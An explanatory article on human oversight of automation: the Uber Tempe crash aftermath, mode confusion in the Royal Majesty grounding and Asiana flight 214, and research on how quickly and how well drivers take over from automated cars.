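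Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph). At that speed, full braking at 0.92 g stops a car in about 7 metres, a third of the distance needed at the car's speed in Tempe.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber's own software no longer suppressed braking and could brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also kept an object's past positions when its label changed and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

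In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, on a scenario its engineers already knew, and did not test the operators. The NTSB said the second operator and the live monitoring only began to address the failures of oversight.

The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate those assessments, including how well the companies monitor their operators. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing operator inattention before allowing them to test.

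### Probable cause and predictable inattention

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency.

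Green considers this contradictory. He argues that if 72 uneventful loops would make almost anyone stop watching, the company that designed the job is the cause. He suggests that investigators tend to pick the last person who could in theory have prevented an accident as its cause, and cites a review by Holden in which the NTSB found a human cause in 26 of 27 accidents. He also objects that "automation complacency" merely renames the inattention it is supposed to explain.

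The NTSB criticised Uber at length in its findings, although it says its investigations do not assign fault or blame. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, went further in a separate statement, calling the crash predictable and avoidable. He also accused Uber's managers of complacency for removing the second person from the test cars when testing was going well.

Green is right that Uber should have expected operators to stop paying attention. But that tendency does not make an operator certain to stream a television show throughout a trip, and the NTSB treated the 26.5-second glance as deliberate. A systematic review of other operators' recordings could have shown how common such behaviour was. Whether the operator's eyes drifted from the road or she chose to look away matters less for judging the human fallback than for assigning blame, since Uber's design failed either way.

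The courts dealt only with Vasquez's conduct. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Green writes in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber escaped all liability, but the company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum, according to Streetsblog USA (2020).

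## Misreading what the automation is doing: Royal Majesty and Asiana 214

In Tempe, Vasquez knew that the software was driving and that her job was to watch it. People can also fail to take over because they think the automation is still doing something it has stopped doing. This is mode confusion, which means believing that the automation is in one state, or mode, when it is in another.

The NTSB gives the example of an Air Inter Airbus A320 that hit a mountainside near Strasbourg in January 1992. The same control could set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, and the two displays looked almost identical. The pilots wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 145 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet per minute, so they were descending about four times as fast as they intended.

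A person with mode confusion already has control of something, such as the aircraft's speed, but sees no reason to act. Their skill at the later steps of a takeover cannot help until something reveals the mistake, and by then they may have little time left.

The idea of "mode awareness" comes largely from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation. They used the term for a person's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that mode awareness had become harder to maintain as systems gained more modes and began to switch between them without a direct command from the user.

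### The ship that lost its satellites

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna began to separate from its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked.

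Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from her last known position, speed and compass heading, so it could not correct for wind and current pushing her sideways. An east-north-easterly wind pushed her off her track at an average of about half a knot (just under 1 km/h), and by the time she ran aground she was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) west of it.

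The receiver did signal the change with a one-second chirp like a wristwatch's, and then showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in letters much smaller than the position figures, which looked the same as before. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had not used its connection for a loud external alarm.

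The autopilot should have been the next safeguard. The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that marking. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver without a signal to send blank data or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check the marking.

The autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and was designed to sound an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same speed and heading. They agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted, so the alarm never sounded. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on her intended track until shortly before she ran aground.

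### Checks that shared the same error

The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, roughly the length of the whole voyage. Counting from the final loss of signal, it was about 33 hours. During that time, three officers took turns on watch and the ship's master regularly visited the bridge.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the radar map and both were wrong.

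A separate receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The second officer said he treated the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the drift, which would have reached about 14 nautical miles by 17:00 if it had grown steadily. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C fault and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

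Several clues that did not depend on the GPS came up that evening.

| Time, 10 June | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appears on radar where the chief officer expects the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He assumes it is that buoy, although the sun's glare hides it; it was probably one marking a wreck |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights, later identified as being on Nantucket | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledges the reports but does nothing |
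| 21:45 | The master asks whether the next buoy has come into view | The second officer says he has seen it, but he has not |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veers to the left, then sharply to the right | The second officer switches to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The master sees Nantucket on the radar and orders a hard right turn | The ship runs aground before the helmsman can respond |

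The crew had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual three metres of water under the keel. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting could have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The second officer said he reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. He was using the GPS position to dismiss evidence that it was wrong. The master was more careful and asked about the first buoy three times. But he relied on his officers' reports and the same map, so his checks could not expose the error either.

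The crew had learned to expect a loud autopilot alarm and a jumping radar map when the GPS signal failed, because earlier dropouts of a few minutes had usually caused both. The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them during those dropouts. On this voyage there was no alarm and the map was steady, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS. The NTSB, citing Wiener and Curry's 1980 work on cockpit automation, called this a "primary/backup inversion," in which people come to rely on the backup warning and stop checking the instrument it is supposed to back up.

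### The autothrottle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear. A captain training on the 777 was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring, and a relief first officer was observing. This was the trainee's first visual approach in a real 777 without a radio signal to guide the descent.

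The autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, should have kept the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots (254 km/h). The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how it stopped doing so.

Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. To get down faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to an altitude the pilot has set. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

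Roger Cox, a former airline pilot who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains that pilots of older models had to switch off the autothrottle to adjust thrust temporarily. HOLD lets them do this with the autothrottle still connected, by leaving the thrust levers under the pilot's control.

The pilots could also have restored speed control by accident through their flight directors, the displays that guide their steering. Each pilot has a flight director switch, and Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off during a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots, but on this flight they were never off together.

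The trainee thought the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he moved the levers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of a presentation by Cox and William Bramble, another NTSB investigator. He also relied on a protection that "wakes up" the autothrottle if the aircraft gets too slow. That protection works when the autothrottle is disconnected, but not when it is connected and in HOLD, according to Informa Markets. An instructor had demonstrated the protection to him in a simulator, and he told investigators he was "astonished" that it had not worked.

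### Seventeen seconds to notice, seven to recover

The cockpit display highlighted the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. Asiana's procedures required the trainee to announce that he was selecting flight level change, but he had not, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to 137 knots and was still losing speed with the engines at idle. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point, whatever mode the autothrottle was in.

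Bramble said that the instructor did not detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the trainee did not detect it for at least 24. Both were busy, and neither expected to have to watch the speed. The trainee had also lost a cue he could have felt through the controls. Pilots normally trim the aircraft so that the control column needs no steady force, and then have to pull harder as the aircraft slows. The trainee had not trimmed and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice.

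A low-speed alarm sounded, and the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward four seconds later, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014). NTSB slides show that he called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots, 27 knots too slow. By then it could no longer climb away.

Published accounts differ on how many seconds were left before impact. AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* gives the NTSB's preliminary readings from the cockpit recorder. The call of "speed" came seven seconds before impact, the stall warning four seconds before, and the call to go around 1.5 seconds before. AOPA, the American pilots' association, reports that the crew began the go-around 11 seconds before impact. The most likely explanation is that the alarm sounded about 11 seconds before impact and the instructor added thrust about four seconds later.

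The crew was also slow to act after noticing the problem. The NTSB found that they knew at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too low and too slow, but did not begin the go-around until it was below 100 feet. According to Bramble, each captain believed that the other was responsible for starting it. If the crew had noticed at 500 feet, they could probably have hesitated that long and still avoided the crash.

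### Why more time and more people did not help

The officers of the Royal Majesty had 33 hours to find their error, while the Asiana crew had well under a minute. A long time budget helps only if people know that it has started. For most of the voyage, the officers could have put the ship back on course by turning the wheel, but they didn't because they thought it was already on course.

The ship usually had one officer in charge of the watch, while the aircraft had three pilots in the cockpit. Extra people help most when they make different mistakes. If each pilot has a 50% chance of missing a mode change, and those chances are independent, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a shared belief that the autothrottle is controlling the speed, the figure stays at 50%. The ship's lookouts saw the red lights and the discoloured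 water, but the only person they told trusted the map.

In both cases the system changed state with only a weak signal, and the people in charge had reason to trust it. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen about three years of accurate GPS positions, while the Asiana trainee's confidence came partly from a simulator demonstration. The mistake was easier to discover on the aircraft, because its speed display was correct throughout and any of the pilots could have found the problem by looking at it. The ship's map was wrong, so an officer who watched it closely would have become more confident in the wrong position. More careful monitoring is not enough to catch that kind of failure, because people need a second source of information.

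### Blaming the design or the crew

The NTSB gave design more weight in the Royal Majesty case than in Asiana 214. For the Royal Majesty, it listed deficiencies in the design of the bridge system as part of the probable cause, alongside the officers' overreliance on it, their poor training and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. For Asiana 214, the probable cause consisted entirely of things the crew did or failed to do. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, only as a contributing factor.

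Even that was an "unusual step", according to *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014), an Associated Press report in Wings Magazine. Asiana wanted the NTSB to go further. It accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to do so. According to KQED, the airline also said that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

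The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that "the human must be the boss" even in highly automated aircraft, according to ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco*. Another board member, Robert Sumwalt, focused on how the autothrottle's behaviour was documented, saying that "nowhere in the documentation is it clear".

One key question is whether 777 pilots could be expected to know about the exception. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) claims they knew it well and called it the "FLCH trap" (FLCH stands for flight level change). But the head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB, "I don't think it was widely known at all", according to FlightGlobal. An Asiana ground instructor said he had warned a group of students, including the trainee, about it. Cox said the airline did not then change its manuals or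 ask Boeing about it.

The crew were at fault regardless of what they knew about HOLD. At 500 feet, their speed, thrust and descent rate were all reasons not to continue, and Asiana's rules required them to go around. But it is unwise to rely on training alone, because the trainee had heard that the speed protection didn't work in HOLD and still relied on it, and three qualified pilots missed the display. A system that kept protecting the speed in HOLD would have worked whether or not they remembered. The NTSB recommended a simpler design, better training on the system and more manual flying.

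### How often people miss a mode change

Accident reports cannot show how often this happens, because they seldom include crews who miss a mode change but then notice the falling speed. The 777 had been in service for 18 years when the NTSB reported on Asiana 214, and pilots can use flight level change several times in a flight.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes looked at the display without working out what the mode would make the aircraft do. The sample was small and the researchers designed the scenario to be difficult,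 so the study shows that experienced pilots miss mode changes, but not how often they do so on an ordinary flight.

Surveys give less direct evidence of such misreadings. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown with it on scheduled services for about three months. They estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about it in service rather than in the classroom. The NTSB cited a study of 100 marine accidents that found inadequate knowledge of equipment had contributed to 35. The most common problem was misusing radar or not using it at all, so the figure covers much more than mode confusion.

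Drivers face a similar problem when a car's steering assistance switches off but its cruise control keeps working. The car keeps its speed and, on a straight road, may stay in its lane for a few seconds, so little changes except a symbol on the dashboard. The drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg test track made a different mistake, because they knew the automation was on but misjudged what it would do. In cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, drivers may also mistake Level 2 for Level 3 and look away when they still need to watch the road.

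## How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator. The car drives itself until it issues a takeover request or an obstacle appears, and a computer records how long the driver then takes to start steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in that time.

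### Starting and stopping the clock

Under the International Organization for Standardization's definition, takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but researchers disagree about when that is, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure, because getting physically ready takes a similar amount of time across situations and may be largely reflex.

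Gripping the wheel moves it slightly, so researchers usually count a driver as having resumed control only when an input passes a threshold. The most common threshold is a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed to 10% of its travel. Some laboratories use the steering wheel's acceleration instead, and others count any input. If a driver touches the brake after 1.8 seconds and presses it to 10% after 2.3 seconds, a laboratory that counts any input would report a time half a second shorter than one that uses the 10% threshold.

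The starting point for measuring takeover time can also be unclear. In one experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the takeover request, so they could respond early. Zhang and colleagues left out such studies because nobody can tell whether the drivers responded to the obstacle or the request.

Under partial automation on real roads, drivers often take over without a request from the car, so their response time can't be measured from one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers and reviewed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, often because braking switches the system off. The typical driver acted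 0.08 seconds before disengagement, but the recordings don't show how long drivers took to recognise the problem.

### The 2019 baseline

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. Each average is for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. Near the low end, drivers in an experiment by de Winter and colleagues took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

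The best evidence about what affects takeover time comes from studies that compared two conditions and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average differences from these comparisons.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time | Five or fewer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower | No |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower | No |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no other task | 1.19 s slower | Yes |
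| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower | Yes |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | 0.29 s slower | No |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster | No |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster | No |
| Request by sound or by vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 s faster for each | Yes |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster | Yes |

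Comparing averages across studies can be misleading. Drivers took longer on average to resume control in conditions with a takeover request (2.75 seconds) than in conditions without one (2.40 seconds), although a request made drivers faster when researchers tested both in the same study. The average with requests was probably longer because those studies more often simulated conditional automation, with longer time budgets and drivers busy with something else.

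Holding a phone probably slows drivers so much because they have to put it down and move their arms. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. A driver watching a film on a fixed screen has to look up, but their hands are already free.

The advantage of sound over a purely visual signal also makes sense, since a driver looking elsewhere can miss a light. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator study of 40 people in which drivers got both a sound and an icon on the central console when the automation switched off. Half of the drivers said they had not seen the icon.

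The effect of practice suggests that the overall average takeover time is too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had done one shortly before. Participants were about a second slower on their first takeover, and a driver whose car has not handed back control in months is more like someone facing a first takeover.

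Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. It starts from a typical urgent experiment with conditional automation, an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no other road users to consider. The estimated takeover time is 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies it by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver in both situations would therefore take

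$$2.15 \times 1.26 \times 1.20 \approx 3.25 \text{ seconds}$$

In this urgent case, the model predicts that holding a device adds only about 0.56 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds in the direct comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the model multiplies takeover times by a factor, which adds fewer seconds when drivers are already fast.

Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even though several studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but they may also be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to. Later research has not settled whether age matters. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers were slower and another in which age made no significant difference.

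### What changed by 2026

Liang and colleagues searched for articles up to 2025 but did not calculate a new overall average, because they considered the earlier meta-analyses rigorous enough. The newer experiments they list are consistent with the 2019 findings. In four studies published between 2021 and 2024, with time budgets of 3 to 15 seconds, average takeover times ranged from 1.75 to 3.47 seconds.

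Liang and colleagues' review identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time, including drowsiness, fatigue and how well the driver understands the traffic situation. These factors interact, so it is hard to isolate any one of them or to compare experiments that combine them differently. They conclude that no single takeover time applies to every situation, and that designers who rely on averages will underestimate how much time slower drivers need.

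### Drivers use the time they are given

Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, which was one of the clearest effects in the 2019 data. Takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds at high urgency, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. Zhang and colleagues classed urgency as high if a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants had instructions to react as fast as possible, and as low if a collision was at least 15 seconds away or none was foreseeable.

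An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), which Liang and colleagues include in their review, shows the same pattern up to a point.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left for the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers with extra time took over later, but they still had most of that extra time left. A longer takeover time can therefore come with a larger safety margin.

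Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's distinction, from research on ordinary braking, between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. A driver with 15 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking the wheel, while a driver with three seconds may have to brake before knowing what is behind. The 2.25-second average therefore doesn't show that drivers in urgent situations were readier than the others, and some may have acted before they understood the scene. Sekadakis and Yannis, who reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (2025), found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering.

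Takeover times vary widely when the request isn't urgent. Eriksson and Stanton observed 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Jalopnik's *Humans Are Really Bad At The Most Critical Part*. The car asked them to take over during normal motorway driving. Wang and Zhou report that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest response would have been far too late for a system that kept driving for only ten seconds, but that driver had no reason to hurry. The experiment shows how long people take at their own pace, which is relevant to a car that asks drivers to take over well before a motorway exit. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they could respond in an emergency.

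### The slow tail

Crashes are most likely to involve the slowest drivers, so a design that suits the average driver can still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions between the mean takeover time and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times are spread. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to widen the gap between the average and the slowest.

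An experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) shows how large the tail might be. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The share of slow responses depends on the shape of the distribution, which these two figures do not reveal. A log-normal distribution is a reasonable assumption because it has no negative times and a long tail of slow ones. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a mean time m and standard deviation s,

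$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right) \approx 0.166, \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \approx 1.383$$

The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is then

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For seven seconds, the value in brackets is 1.38, which puts about 8% of drivers beyond that time. For ten seconds, it is 2.26, which leaves about 1%.

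If drivers had ten seconds to take over, roughly one in 80 would not have touched the controls by the end of that time. About one in 12 would have less than three seconds left for the manoeuvre.

The assumed shape matters most for the rarest cases. If the times themselves followed a bell curve, about 7% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds, almost the same as in the log-normal example, but only about 0.1% would take longer than ten seconds, less than a tenth of the log-normal figure. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median, which is some evidence of a long tail of slow times. In the log-normal example, the mean is about 9% higher, so the assumed tail is not unusually long.

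The example could still be wrong in either direction. These drivers were in a low-urgency situation, and some of the slow ones would probably have hurried if they had seen a hazard. On the other hand, takeover times leave out anyone who never responded, which Zhang and colleagues say sometimes happened. If a share q of drivers never responds, the total share who fail to act within t seconds is

$$q + (1 - q) \times P(T > t)$$

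If 1% never responded, the share of failures at ten seconds would rise from about 1.2% to 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues also note that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, so they say their averages cannot be used to estimate how likely a crash is or to set a safe time budget.

### Real cars and trained drivers

Only five of the 129 studies took place in real cars. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism had no significant effect on takeover time, but people may feel less need to hurry when a crash cannot hurt them. The researchers consider simulators more trustworthy for showing what makes drivers faster or slower than for measuring exactly how long they take.

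The largest set of real-road times comes from California, which required companies testing self-driving cars to report how long their test drivers took to take control after an alert that the technology had failed. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds across 487.

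*"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) extended the analysis to 2017, using data on 1,143 disengagements. Liang and colleagues report that the average time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. They calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies.

Liang and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that simulators and real cars can give substantially different results, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the real car from the effect of the driver. The companies' test drivers had formal training, watched the road constantly and had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary. In 377 of the 520 conditions in the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers were doing something else when they had to take over. The Californian figures are therefore better evidence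 about alert professionals than about car owners.

The companies also measured the times themselves, and some gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second". Dixit and colleagues say that California's definition leaves out perception time. A longer series is unlikely because only early versions of the annual report required these times, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

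Even among these drivers, groups with similar average times can differ in how often they take over slowly. Google and Mercedes-Benz had almost identical averages, but the standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. If both sets of times were log-normal, about 0.6% of Google's takeovers and 2.9% of Mercedes-Benz's would have taken longer than three seconds.

Owners may well be slower to resume control than test drivers. Dixit and colleagues cite a study by Fambro and colleagues in which people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars than in test vehicles. Dixit and colleagues also found that the Californian reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles in autonomous mode. They attribute this to growing trust, but the companies did not measure trust.

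The NTSB estimated that the operator in Tempe had two to four seconds to see Elaine Herzberg and begin to respond. The Californian drivers' average of 1.14 seconds would have been fast enough, but they were reacting to an alert, which the operator in Tempe did not get in time. The 34 conditions without a takeover request in the 2019 meta-analysis are a closer match. Their average of 2.40 seconds would have been fast enough with four seconds available, but not with two.

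## How well drivers drive after resuming control

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, so it doesn't measure whether that input was the right one. In a 2015 simulator experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, the drivers who braked did so after 1.88 seconds on average, yet 25 of the 89 participants crashed. Drivers in an experiment by Kerschbaum and colleagues took 2.64 seconds on average, and nobody crashed in 270 takeovers. Kerschbaum's drivers had a time budget of seven seconds, while Zeeb's had four to five seconds and dense traffic in the next lane. Gold (2016) used both experiments in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* to test whether a model could predict how well drivers take over.

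### Acting before understanding

In the experiments Gold examined, drivers looked up from what they were doing about half a second after a takeover request. Drivers then put their hands back on the wheel while still working out what is ahead and beside them. Gold argues that under time pressure drivers choose and carry out a response before they fully understand the situation. His evidence is that drivers with less time reacted sooner but drove worse, as in his first experiment, which compared time budgets of five and seven seconds.

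A fast takeover can also be a good one. In another of Gold's experiments, 24 drivers did four side tasks. A task that mainly occupied the hands led to the slowest takeovers but the gentlest steering. A memory task led to faster takeovers and left the most time before a collision, probably because drivers could watch the road while doing it and already knew part of what they needed to know when the request came.

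The strength of the first response also matters. Suppose a car at speed v would hit a stationary obstacle in t seconds if it didn't slow down. The distance left is vt, and a car braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop, so it stops in time only if

$$t \geq \frac{v}{2a}$$

To stop short of a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, a driver braking hard at 8 metres per second squared must start about 2.3 seconds before the projected collision. A driver braking half as hard must start about 4.5 seconds before it. With a five-second budget, a driver who starts braking after 1.88 seconds has 3.1 seconds left, which is enough only for the harder braking, though both responses could have the same takeover time.

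### What each measure of quality misses

One common measure of takeover quality is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the takeover.

| Measure | Sign of a poor takeover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The car hits something | Near misses |
| Minimum time to collision | The driver avoids the obstacle at the last moment | Danger to traffic behind or beside the car |
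| Peak acceleration | Hard braking or a sharp swerve | Whether the situation required it |
| Lane position | The car wanders or leaves its lane | Hazards the driver fails to see while steering steadily |
| Mirror checks | The driver changes lanes without looking | Whether the driver understood what the mirror showed |

The same driver can do worse on one of these measures and better on another. Gold compared drivers under 28 with drivers over 60 and found no difference in takeover time. The older group braked harder, which is worse on peak acceleration, but kept a longer minimum time to collision. They also crashed less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Harsh braking can therefore be part of a safe takeover.

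Mirror checks are also an ambiguous measure of takeover quality. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers who looked longer at the side mirrors tended to steer more sharply, which suggests that they were struggling rather than being careful. Drivers' opinions of their own takeovers are a poor measure too, because the most satisfied drivers tended to check their mirrors only briefly, rate their own skill highly and accept more risk.

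Many researchers don't measure takeover quality objectively. Cao, Zhou and colleagues read 107 papers in full for *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) and excluded 21 because they had no objective measure of takeover quality. Soares, Lobo and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator papers for *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021). All 36 reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and eight reported crashes.

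### How often drivers crash in experiments

Of the eight papers with crash figures, four reported no crashes. In the others, crash rates ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the time budget, the side task and where drivers were looking. The experiments differ so much that an average would mean little, and knowing which conditions lead to crashes is more useful.

Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, fitted statistical models to 753 simulator takeovers and tested them on 729 others. One model estimates the probability of a crash from factors such as the time budget, the surrounding traffic and how many takeovers the driver has already had. Gold's thesis compares such predictions with the crashes that occurred.

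| Experiment | Time budget | Takeovers | Crashes | Predicted crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeeb and colleagues, dense traffic | 4.15 to 5.15 s | 89 | 25 (28.1%) | 24.5% |
| Gold, light traffic | 6 s | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 7.6% |
| Gold, no traffic | 6 s | 88 | 2 (2.3%) | 0.4% |
| Lorenz and colleagues | 7 s | 43 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Kerschbaum and colleagues | 7 s | 270 | 0 | 0.25% |

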